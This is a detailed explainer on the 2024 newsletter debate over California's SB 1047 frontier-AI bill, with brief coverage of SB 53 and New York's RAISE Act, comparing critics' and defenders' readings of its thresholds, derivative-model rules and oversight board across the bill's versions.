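# Newsletter explainers defending SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

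## The three bills, the critics' guides and the replies

Between 2024 and 2026, the legislatures of California and New York took up three bills on frontier AI (the largest and most capable general-purpose models), and writers for and against the bills published guides to them. The first exchange came in February 2024, the month California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Hoover Institution, wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024), a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, answered in *On the Proposed California SB 1047* (2024). He went through the bill section by section and found that it would ban none of the open models that existed then.

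An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run or alter a copy. Both men mostly called such models "open source". Whether SB 1047 applied to a model depended mainly on how much computing was used to train it. The bill set the threshold at 10^26 FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, over the whole of training, which Mowshowitz said nobody had yet reached. It called models above the threshold "covered models". The February text also covered any model that developers could expect to perform about as well as the state of the art on the usual benchmarks, however little computing it had used.

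Ball built much of his case on that second route, the performance test. He pointed out that open developers compete on efficiency and keep matching older leading models at a fraction of the size, so the test would cover startups as well as giants. If a developer could not certify a covered model as safe, the bill required safeguards before release, including some to stop people from making a derivative model (a modified copy) that caused a catastrophe. A developer can do little to prevent that once it has published the weights. Mowshowitz read the performance test as covering only the very top of the field. By his count, at most three existing models might meet it (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude), and all three were closed. The bill exempted anyone building on somebody else's model, and most open models are built that way.

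Ball and Mowshowitz were partly addressing different questions. Ball wrote about new open models, while Mowshowitz counted existing ones, though he allowed that Meta and Mistral, two companies that publish weights, might have to worry later. Ball's "all" was wrong under the February text, which required almost nothing of developers if their new open model was behind the frontier and under the computing threshold, or was adapted from an existing model. But Ball's concern was fair for open models at the frontier, and a count of existing models does not address it. By April Ball was making a narrower claim. He wrote, in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that the bill could make it "nearly impossible" to open-source models at the current frontier.

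Mowshowitz also made a mistake when he wrote that, "unless I am missing something", no one was telling developers they could not train a model. The bill required a developer without a safety determination to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remained, and Ball had quoted that clause in the post Mowshowitz was answering.

### What the bills set out to do

SB 1047 aimed to make the developers of covered models plan for a catastrophe. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to protect the model against theft before training began and to be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol for managing catastrophic risk and publish it with redactions. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical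 harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in specified kinds of damage, or something comparably grave. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could sue. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. The bill also protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

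The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it on 2 July, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The full Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, citing concerns about which models it covered.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Newsom signed it that September. In June, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which also required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul later signed it on the condition that the legislature amend it, which it then did. New York calls this a chapter amendment.

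All three bills put their main duties on the companies that train the biggest models and do not regulate most people who use or build on those models. Much of the argument over the bills has therefore been about exactly who is covered, and whether that could include a startup, a university lab or a person adapting a downloaded model.

### The defenders

Mowshowitz wrote more than anyone else on the defending side. His posts are examples of counter-guides, explainers that go through a bill's text to answer critics' descriptions of it. In the February post, he comments on each section of the bill in order, then quotes Ball and the definition Ball relied on, and points out where the two differ. On 2 May 2024, after a burst of objections on Twitter and Substack, he published a much longer post in question-and-answer form. He sorted the objections into misreadings and real flaws, and proposed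 new wording for the flaws. A shortened version appeared in the magazine Asterisk as *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (2024). The last of the three posts, *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), came out on 20 August. It opens with a summary for people who will read no further, followed by a list of the latest amendments and then the clauses, each with a plain-English translation.

The format's great merit is that it prints the clause beside the explanation, so a suspicious reader can check one against the other. Its weakness is the choice of opponents. In Asterisk, Mowshowitz answered Ball, who had read the bill and quoted it at length. He also answered a call to action from an advocacy group, the Alliance for the Future, which claimed that a new state office could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. The group's claim is easy to refute, and refuting it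 doesn't answer Ball, but the two appear close together on the page.

He plainly sympathized with the bill's purpose throughout, and readers should allow for that, but he also criticized the bill. In February he disliked California acting as if it were the federal government and called the public computing cluster "a terrible idea". Most of his other complaints were the opposite of Ball's. He thought the penalties were too weak and the loopholes too many, and he wanted the text to take existential risk more seriously.

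The journalists Shakeel Hashim, who founded Transformer, and Garrison Lovely, a freelance reporter, also defended the bills in newsletters. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, covered SB 1047 in its own newsletter. Scott Alexander published the supporters' account on Astral Codex Ten after the veto. Wiener wrote an open letter on 1 July 2024 answering the bill's critics in the investment world. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a commentary on misdescriptions of the bill on 27 September, two days before the veto.

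Some of these defenders had a direct stake. In California a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes the bill and often helps to draft it, while the legislator who carries it is its author. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing of 2 April, named three co-sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm. The Center's newsletter was therefore explaining a bill that its own affiliate had sponsored. Wiener's letter likewise defended his own bill. Its facts may be right, but it carries less independent weight than its official letterhead might suggest.

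Legislative staff also answered the bill's critics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June, included a few paragraphs meant to correct "misconception" about the bill. It said the bill would not create a licensing regime or impose a ban above a set amount of computing, and that downloaded open models would not contain a kill switch.

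But in the same analysis, the committee accepted part of a critic's objection. The early June text of the bill had a "limited duty exemption", an optional certificate that released a developer from most duties for a model it judged safe. To get the certificate at the outset, a developer had to make that judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. That was an overstatement, since a developer could skip the certificate and follow the ordinary safety rules, as Mowshowitz had pointed out in May. The committee still agreed that the arrangement was confusing, and it removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model then had to carry out the full set of duties, so the industry did not gain from the change.

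### The critics

Ball's February post was itself a guide to the bill. He reproduced its definitions of a covered model and a hazardous capability, and much of its list of duties, with commentary. He told readers that he was not a lawyer, that he wrote for himself and not for Hoover, and that his argument assumed open-source AI was good for the world on balance. During 2024 he moved from Hoover to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sits. Hoover and Mercatus are both research centers known for favoring free markets.

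Brian Chau, a campaigner who ran the Alliance for the Future, called on California to block the bill in his newsletter, From the New World. He described the Center for AI Safety as "an extremist organization" and named it as co-sponsor. The legislature lists the Center's Action Fund instead, but the error hardly affects his point about who was behind the bill.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups in exchange for equity, both had money at stake. According to a later post by Chau at From the New World, each sent an open letter with hundreds of startups opposing the bill. Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio includes Mistral, one of the two companies Mowshowitz had named in February as likely to come under the bill one day. Y Combinator's interest was less direct. Hardly any startup in its program could spend $100 million on training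 a model, but many build on models that others release and would suffer if those releases stopped.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera who teaches at Stanford, opposed SB 1047 in letters to the readers of his education company, DeepLearning.AI. In one, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he argued that the bill would stifle innovation and open source in the name of safety. Ng also runs AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research lab Answer.AI and a longtime teacher of machine learning, argued on behalf of people who adapt open models for their own purposes. The organized opposition in Sacramento came from three trade associations: the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

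By midsummer the two sides had become entrenched. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, a report for Fortune, said Wiener had compared them to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in West Side Story. After the veto Kevin Frazier, a law professor, said on a podcast from the legal site Lawfare that the bill had become "a litmus test" for membership of the AI safety community. That gives some reason to distrust confident readings from either side, since by then others could infer a person's allegiance from their view of a subclause. The two sides still talked, and Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund debated Ball on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, where the host remarked on how much had changed since he first covered the bill in May.

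### The versions of SB 1047

The bill changed a great deal between February and September 2024, when the legislature printed twelve versions of it. The dates below come from the official prints, and from June onward they match the list in *Bill Texts* (2024) by LegiScan, which tracks state legislation. The description of the changes draws on the two committee analyses, Mowshowitz's August list and the enrolled text, the final version that goes to the governor.

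| Text dated (2024) | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Introduced. Covers models above 10^26 FLOP or of similar performance; developers certify a "positive safety determination" or take on safety duties |
| 20 March | Amended before the Senate Judiciary hearing; the drafters left "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model by mistake |
| 8, 16 and 30 April | "Models" replaces "Systems" in the title; the limited duty exemption takes the place of the positive safety determination |
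| 16 May | Last Senate text, which the Senate passed on 21 May |
| 5 June | By this version, a covered model must also cost over $100 million to train, and heavy retraining (over 25 percent of the original computing) ends a copy's status as a derivative model |
| 20 June | Ends the limited duty exemption; sets the retraining line at 3 × 10^25 FLOP; requires outside audits from 2028; lets a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, move the computing thresholds from 2027 |
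| 3 July | Follows the Assembly Judiciary vote of 2 July; Wiener had agreed to rework enforcement and whistleblower protection with that committee |
| 19 August | Reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance as the standard; the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division and a uniform-pricing rule go; retraining must cost over $10 million to create a new covered model |
| 22 August | Last amendments before the Assembly vote; the definitions of critical harm and full shutdown stay the same |
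| 3 September | Enrolled text |

Amendments to SB 1047 could make a claim that was true in May false by September, so each claim should be judged against the version of the bill that was current when the writer made it. In May, for example, Mowshowitz said the bill did not create a new regulator, because its Frontier Model Division would sit inside an existing department, issue guidance and process paperwork, but could not enforce rules or block a release. That described the Division's powers well enough, though most people would call a new division with its own staff and fees a new state office. Seven weeks later his answer was out of date. The June text let the Division reset the computing thresholds by regulation and put it in charge of accrediting the auditors whose certificates developers would need before release. In August legislators removed the Division. A board remained to issue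 guidance, set thresholds and regulate audits, as the legislative tracking firm MultiState noted in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

Critics' claims also changed over time. When Mowshowitz answered Ball in Asterisk in May, he quoted Ball's line about outlawing all new open-source models, which Ball had written in February about the bill as it then stood. By May, Ball had published a narrower version of the claim and the bill had been amended several times. The original claim was still wrong, but Asterisk's readers would not have learned that Ball had narrowed it.

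The official text lagged behind announced amendments, which complicates the dating. Wiener announced his largest set of changes on Thursday 15 August, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that the amendments had removed the perjury penalty. The new text is dated 19 August. Anyone who wrote on the 17th that SB 1047 contained a perjury penalty described the official text correctly but had missed the announced change, and it would be harsh to call that a misreading. Mowshowitz published his guide on the 20th, describing what was "likely" the final form of the bill. The Assembly amended it again two days later. His guess held up reasonably well, since the definitions of critical harm and full shutdown that he quoted match the enrolled text.

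An amendment is also weak evidence about who had read the earlier version correctly. Legislators change a clause because it was faulty, because it was sound but easy to attack, or because they need votes. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury provision even as it removed the provision. The supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributed the removal of the Frontier Model Division to stakeholders' worries about institutional overhead and conceded nothing about the division's legal powers. Some of the pressure came from Anthropic, the developer of Claude and a company the bill would have regulated. Anthropic had offered to support the bill if it was amended, and Mowshowitz traced many of the August changes to its suggestions. He considered some of them clear improvements and others compromises that weakened the bill.

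Much of the dispute was about consequences, which are harder to judge from a bill's text. Ball wrote in February that if the law applied to every model distributed in California, it would probably "spell the end of America's leadership in AI". Mowshowitz called the idea laughable. SB 1047 never took effect, so neither forecast was tested.

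## Which developers SB 1047 covered and who could change the thresholds

Whether SB 1047 applied to startups depended on its definition of a covered model, and legislators rewrote that definition in the spring of 2024 and again in June. To see what the changes did, suppose that in 2027 a startup spends $20 million on computing to train a model. The training uses fewer than 10^26 operations, but because methods have improved, the model performs as well as one trained with just over 10^26 operations in 2024.

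| Text (2024) | Which newly trained models it covers | The startup's model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance on the usual benchmarks for state-of-the-art models | Covered on one reading, outside on another |
| April and May | Over 10^26 operations, or enough computing to match a model trained with over 10^26 operations in 2024 | Covered |
| 5 June to the final text | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Outside |

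The February result is uncertain because the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the bill's title when Wiener introduced it, uses the ambiguous phrase "similar performance". The phrase could mean similar to a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which would fix the standard permanently and cover the startup. It could also mean similar to the state of the art at the time, as Mowshowitz read it, and by 2027 a model at the 2024 level would probably be well behind. In February 2024 the two readings gave much the same result, so nobody had to choose between them. Even if the bill covered the startup's model, the startup could avoid most of the duties by certifying that the model scored below another one already judged safe.

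The spring text removed the doubt by fixing the standard at the 2024 level, which was worse for the startup. Since the cost of reaching that level would fall, the test would cover more companies each year. The startup could claim the limited duty exemption if its model was weaker than one that already had the exemption. Otherwise, it would have to make its own case for safety or follow the full rules. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also caught a stray "in 2024" in the computing test, which could have been read literally to exclude every model trained after that year.

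The 5 June print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the performance test with a cost test. A model was now covered only if it exceeded both the computing-power threshold and $100 million in training costs, which the developer calculated from average cloud prices. Only computing counted toward the $100 million, not salaries or data. A startup that spent $20 million on computing to train a new model was therefore not covered, however good the model was. This remained the rule for newly trained models, but heavy retraining of another developer's covered model had a separate threshold.

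Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives a sensible reason for the price test, which is that computing gets cheaper, so a limit based on computing alone would eventually catch small companies. But the commentary wrongly claims that SB 1047 originally defined covered models only by how much computing went into them. The bill included a performance test from the first day, and that test was the part of the definition that critics had the best grounds to attack.

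### Startups and the performance test

Ball read the text correctly when he claimed in February that the performance test would reach startups. Mowshowitz answered "Um, no", and said that the companies that might have to worry later were "not small start-ups". That was a fair estimate of who could meet the test in 2024, but Ball's point was that the test made no exception for small companies. Mistral, one of the companies Mowshowitz had in mind, is also an awkward example because it was a young company funded by venture capital.

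Near the top of his post, Mowshowitz quoted Wiener's summary that the standards applied "only to the largest models, not startups". But the February text also covered small models with frontier performance, which a startup could build. Wiener's description became much more accurate in June, when the bill added a price test.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, extended the objection in the spring, arguing that the performance clause existed to protect incumbents by ensuring that a company matching them with a smaller model could not also save on compliance. Mowshowitz replied in May that the aim was to make capable models safe, and that the bill counted operations only because they are the best available guide to capability. He expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs, but granted that the rules might protect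 incumbents somewhat.

Nothing in the text shows the motive Chilson alleged, and concern about safety explains the clause at least as well. His point about the clause's effect is better, because Mowshowitz assumed an expensive training run when he reassured readers about cost, and the clause could cover cheap ones. In August, Mowshowitz cited his own lightly traded prediction market, which gave an 81 percent chance that a developer could buy one of the bill's yearly audits for less than $500,000. A $500,000 audit would be 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but 2.5 percent of the startup's $20 million.

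In February, Mowshowitz wrote that he liked the clause and that the definition as a whole seemed "clear as day", but in May he conceded that the spring wording was technically ambiguous. A very literal reader could take it to set the standard at the level of the worst model anyone had trained with 10^26 operations, so he proposed a clarification. He also acknowledged that by 2027 small models might perform at the level people then expected of GPT-5. The bill would then start to apply to many more companies, perhaps when none of them could honestly claim an exemption. He still did not think this was too broad, because a low training cost does not make a dangerous model safer.

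In August, Mowshowitz wrote that a very early version of the bill had relied on checking capabilities and "was roundly and rightfully lambasted for it". He now preferred thresholds based on computing and cost, partly because a developer could easily make a model fail any particular benchmark. In February he had raised a similar worry, that developers might hold down their scores to qualify as safe. He had come to agree with the critics about the clause, but the August guide did not mention that he had once defended it.

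### The $100 million floor

A cost threshold protects startups only if it isn't lowered. In his August guide, Mowshowitz reported that in an informal survey someone had run, only about 25 percent of respondents were confident that the threshold could not be lowered. He gave no sample size and did not say who had answered, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the doubt was. He attributed many of the objections he was hearing to this doubt.

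Under the California Legislature's 3 July text of SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division could choose a new computing threshold from 2027. The $100 million condition was set in the statute, and the bill allowed it to change only through a yearly adjustment for inflation. The August amendments kept this arrangement but gave the Division's role to a different office. Legislators would have had to pass another law to lower the $100 million figure.

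Readers who saw only short descriptions of the bill could reasonably make the mistake of thinking that officials would be free to rewrite the whole definition of a covered model. The official digest printed above the July text described the Division's task as updating that definition. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had used nearly the same words in June. After the Assembly vote, a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), introduced "covered models" as a term that "shifts over time".

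Mowshowitz overstated one detail when he wrote that the state could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The state could lower the computing threshold, and that would bring in more models if 10^26 operations still cost more than $100 million. He was "very confident" that they would cost less by 2027. In that case, the $100 million floor would determine who was covered, and lowering the computing threshold would change nothing. His conclusion therefore depended on a plausible forecast of computing prices.

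In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the floor "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage startups routinely had training costs above it. It said that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model, and a company that has raised $100 million may spend it on several models and on staff. The firm was right that the bill did not exempt startups. A startup that spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model would have had the same duties as Google, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that a handful of such startups might exist.

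The letter also argued that ordinary technical progress would soon bring many startups under the bill. It compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison fits the spring text, which set a fixed standard of performance, but not a rule with a minimum cost. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so a model has to be bigger before the bill covers it. People who wanted a stronger bill worried that a model could become dangerous while staying under the minimum.

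SB 1047 set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, or further training, a model that was already covered. The threshold for a new model was more than three times as high. To show how fast coverage would grow, Andreessen Horowitz's letter counted three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. The firm did not name any model that had passed the threshold for new models.

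The firm was more accurate when it wrote that the bill "applies to the fine-tuning of models, regardless of training costs". The July text set the fine-tuning threshold in operations, with no dollar figure, so coverage depended on the amount of computing rather than its cost. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, reaching the threshold would have cost about $30 million. The firm then overstated the bill's reach by writing that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, defined in the July text as those who had trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold.

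Brookings quoted the first of these two claims and attributed it to a misreading of the word "developer", but that explanation fits the second claim much better. Brookings also left out that the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, which made the first claim false, was added to the bill more than two weeks after the letter.

Critics said academics would suffer too. In the spring, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Jeremy Howard warned of a chilling effect on research. Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, later argued that the bill would harm "budding coders" by making them predict every use of their models. Under the spring text, a university lab might in theory have trained a covered model some years later, once it had become cheap to match 2024 performance. Under the final text, the lab would have been covered only if it spent over $100 million on computing for one model or over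 $10 million on fine-tuning one, and Mowshowitz did not expect either to happen.

The bill could still have affected academics indirectly if it had led a company to withhold a model or its weights. Mowshowitz replied that frontier models are too expensive for most academic work anyway, and that Anthropic and others had been willing to give access to the few researchers who needed it. He gave no figures. That access also depends on the company's goodwill, whereas researchers can keep using weights they have downloaded.

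### From a division to a board

Critics also objected to the office that would run the system, the Frontier Model Division. Mowshowitz answered in May that it was only a division within an existing department, but that answer left out how much force its guidance had. Until June, a developer of a covered model without an exemption had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the Division's. The developer's safety protocol also had to meet any further criteria the Division set. Mowshowitz granted elsewhere in the same post that this guidance was open-ended and could change.

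Ball and Tyler Cowen objected, as Mowshowitz summarized it in August, that regulators go looking for things to regulate, whatever powers they start with. Mowshowitz agreed that this had been known to happen. Ball gave his own reasons in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, where he expected the Division to lack expertise and to come under pressure from groups that AI threatens economically, among them lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees. Quoting the bill can't disprove that prediction, but its successive versions show how much power the office would have started with.

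In June the Division gained its power over the computing thresholds, but developers now only had to "consider" its guidance, and a new five-member Board of Frontier Models would supervise the Division. Andreessen Horowitz complained in August that the power over thresholds gave the Division "unchecked discretion" over who was covered. The complaint was wrong about newly trained models, because of the $100 million floor, but fair about fine-tuned models, because the July definition let the Division choose the threshold and set no minimum. Mowshowitz's guide listed the fear of an arbitrarily low fine-tuning threshold under "Moot or False", and it was moot by then, though it had been valid when the firm raised it.

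The August amendments abolished the Division, as Anthropic had requested. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau called this a renaming and accused the Center for AI Safety of misleading people by advertising an "elimination". He was wrong about the renaming, because the Board had been in the bill since June as the Division's supervisor. The amendments expanded the Board from five members to nine and sent most of the developers' reports to the attorney general's office. "Elimination" was accurate, but it would mislead anyone who did not also hear about the Board. Mowshowitz reproduced a list of the amendments, with light edits, in which the Board's expansion comes directly after the Division's removal.

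Ball made a better version of the complaint, writing that the Division "still exists in all but name" because the Board had taken over most of its important functions. He expected the Board's guidance to become binding in practice, whatever its legal status. Mowshowitz stressed that nobody would have to follow it. But he also explained that official guidance would count toward what a court considered reasonable, and a careful company would hesitate to ignore a document that the attorney general could later use against it. They largely agreed about how the guidance would work but disagreed about how much it would burden developers.

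The new Board partly addressed Ball's worry about expertise. It reserved five of its nine seats for people from particular backgrounds: open-source software, the AI industry, AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would fill the other four as they liked. Ball also concluded from the weapons seat that a board needing such an expert was doing the federal government's job. Mowshowitz thought government badly needed people who understood frontier models, and he had seen the Division as a way to get them.

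### Leaving California

Opponents warned that AI companies would leave California to escape the bill. Moving would help only if the bill did not apply to developers outside the state. In May, Mowshowitz was unsure whether it applied to them, but he presumed that nobody meant the law to be so easy to avoid. He argued that even if companies could avoid it by moving, none would do so in the short term, since they already put up with California's taxes and other burdens. He thought a few smaller developers of covered models might leave in later years.

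In his letter of 1 July, Wiener answered more firmly that a company doing business in California would have to comply, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such condition, and the firm was right about the definitions. The July text defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model, and a "person" as almost any individual or organization, without mentioning where they were or whom they sold to. Wiener may still have been right about how a court would apply the law.

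The firm's own conclusion was shakier. It cited a legal presumption that state laws don't apply outside the state, and inferred that developers could avoid the bill by moving out. But the firm also argued in the same letter that the bill was unconstitutional because it placed "tremendous" burdens on interstate commerce. These arguments weaken each other, because a law that applies only within the state can still burden interstate commerce, but less than one that applies to developers wherever they are in the country.

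The letter cited Apple and Meta as evidence that companies do leave, because both had announced that they would withhold some AI models from the European Union. This fits Wiener's account better than the firm's. Neither company had its headquarters in Europe, and both held products back from European customers because European law applies to companies that sell there. Under Wiener's reading, a developer that moved to Texas would also have had to give up its Californian customers to avoid SB 1047.

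Mowshowitz returned to the subject in August and offered to bet that startups would not leave California. He argued that the bill would apply to almost none of them, and that if it did stop the release of a model they relied on, they would lose access to it in every state. This is a good argument about startups, but it leaves out the developers of covered models, who were the ones with a reason to move. A reader commented below the guide that it did not say what would give California authority over a model that a Texas company had trained in Texas.

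## Who answered for a modified model

SB 1047 required almost nothing of people who adapted someone else's model. Until June 2024 this exemption had no upper limit, which was the clearest drafting flaw the defenders conceded.

The California Legislature's February text counted any copy of a model, modified or not, as a derivative, along with any combination of a model with other software. It excluded only models trained "entirely independently". The bill's main duties applied only to developers of covered models that were not derivatives.

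The original developer remained responsible for a modified model. To certify a model as safe, the developer had to rule out hazardous capabilities (the ability to enable the catastrophes listed in the bill), including any that appeared after others modified it. Modification included further training, with no limit on the amount. The California Legislature's print of 16 April kept the same definition of a derivative, although legislators had rewritten much else by then.

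### The Acme example

Mowshowitz illustrated the problem in his May post with an invented company, Acme. It takes Llama 3 400B, a model with about 400 billion parameters that Meta was then training, and trains it for another 10^27 operations. He supposed that the result, Acme-5, would be about as capable as people expected GPT-5 to be. He did not know whether Meta's own training would reach 10^26 operations. Even if it did, Acme would have done ten times as much training as Meta. Acme-5 would still have counted as a derivative because it began as a copy of Llama.

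Under the rule, Acme would not have had to write a safety protocol for Acme-5, even though it would have been one of the most capable models in the world. Meta would have had to answer for capabilities that came from Acme's training if Llama was a covered model, and if Llama fell short of the threshold, nobody would have been responsible for Acme-5. Mowshowitz presumed that regulators and courts would not allow such absurd results, but he saw no reason to take the chance.

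Mowshowitz missed the flaw in February, when he treated derivative status as a simple exemption. In May he credited several critics of the bill with pointing it out. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, noted that someone could build a dangerous model on top of any open model, however harmless the original. Jon Askonas, a political scientist, made a similar point. Mowshowitz dismissed most of what Brian Chau had written about the bill as hyperbole but called Chau's point about unlimited additional training important.

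The critics were right about the definition, but some pushed the argument too far. The bill did not apply to untrained weights, because a model became covered only through the computing used to train it or through its performance. Yet xlr8harder, a pseudonymous commentator, suggested that a developer arguably could not release untrained weights, since someone else might train them into something dangerous. The same coverage rule meant that Pope's point held only for covered open models, and in May there probably weren't any.

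The May post still partly reflected the February reading. A step-by-step guide near the top told anyone with a derivative model, "You do not need to do anything at all." The bill's text at the time did exempt them, and that exemption was the loophole. Mowshowitz guessed that "derivative" would in practice mean that somebody else had paid for most of the computing, but the definition did not require this.

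Another reader who broadly supported the bill reached the same conclusion in a post on a forum for effective altruists, citing Mowshowitz, and made the proposed fix more precise. The writer wanted a model to stop counting as a derivative once someone had added more than 25 percent to either the original computing or the original cost. The cost test would cover a company that improved a model by spending heavily on better data. The original developer would also know how much modification to allow for when testing its own model.

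### Where to draw the line

Mowshowitz thought the original developer should answer for a modified model only if it had done most of the work and borne most of the cost. Nick Moran, a critic of the bill, had compared it to a ban on selling blank books, because the buyer of a blank book can write anything in it. His example was a model that has learned no chemistry until someone fine-tunes it on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison would work if the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training. In Moran's example it would cost very little, because the developer had already done nearly all the work.

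A limit on derivatives could not settle this disagreement. People can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, so the modifications that worried open developers most fell far below any limit under discussion. Mowshowitz wanted the original developer to be responsible for those changes, arguing that ending its responsibility after any fine-tuning would be much the same as having no rules for open models.

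For heavier modification, he proposed a cut-off at 25 percent of the original training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. He was open to other percentages and suggested 10 and 50 as alternatives. The table compares his proposal with the limits legislators adopted. Its last two columns show how many operations someone could add to a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for the result.

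| Text or proposal (2024) | Limit | Original trained with 10^26 | Original trained with 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to May texts | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Mowshowitz, May | 25 percent of the original computing or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 5 June | 25 percent of the original computing | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 20 June and 3 July | 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
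| 19 August to the final text | 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | 3 × 10^25, or more if that costs $10 million or less | The same |

The 25 percent rule entered the bill on 5 June and was in the official text for only fifteen days, since LegiScan dates the next version 20 June. Anyone modifying a model needed to know how much computing had gone into the original, so the 5 June text also required developers who allowed fine-tuning to provide enough information to work that out.

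Mowshowitz called the change "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, which welcomed most of the June amendments but regretted the new $100 million floor. He explained that once someone used more than 25 percent of the original computing to change a model, "it becomes their responsibility, not yours". He was right that the original developer was no longer responsible, but it was less certain that the new developer was. The new developer had duties only if the modified model was itself covered, which meant over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of training. The bill did not say whether the original developer's training counted toward those totals. It probably did, since the definition concerned the model's training and not who had paid for it. If it did not, a company that changed a model using 30 percent of the original computing could have left nobody responsible.

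The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the doubt by writing heavily fine-tuned models into the definition of a covered model. It also replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. For the smallest covered models, this only raised the limit from 25 to 30 percent of the original computing. But for a model trained with 10^27 operations, the fixed limit was only 3 percent. A company could have taken on the full set of duties for such a model after doing a small fraction of the work, which is far from Mowshowitz's principle and, this time, unfair to the modifier.

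The committee was more worried about the original developer. In its analysis, it doubted that anyone could guarantee a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original computing power. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text. OpenAI had also said that its models' behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of the original training data. It still kept the limit, but let the Frontier Model Division revise it from 2027.

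The committee closed a second gap in the definition. The earlier text did not require a derivative to belong to someone other than the original developer, so a company could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed the exemption for the copy.

### The $10 million minimum

In its 19 July summary of SB 1047, the law firm Orrick (2024) gave a fine-tuning limit of 3 × 10^25 operations and no minimum cost. The $10 million minimum, which ended the fear of an arbitrarily low limit, first appeared in the official text on 19 August.

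In his August guide, Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027, so responsibility would then depend on the dollar figure. The original developer's position would have worsened as computing got cheaper, because others could have put more training into its model before they had to answer for the result.

The August amendments also counted only training by a single developer toward the limit. Critics worried that companies would divide a large fine-tuning project among themselves to stay below it. Mowshowitz listed this under "False Claim", although he called it "a reasonable worry to raise" in the next line. He expected a court to recognize when companies had coordinated to evade the limit, which is plausible. But his answer does not cover unconnected companies that improve the same model one after another. Each could stay below the limit, and the original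 developer would still answer for the combined result.

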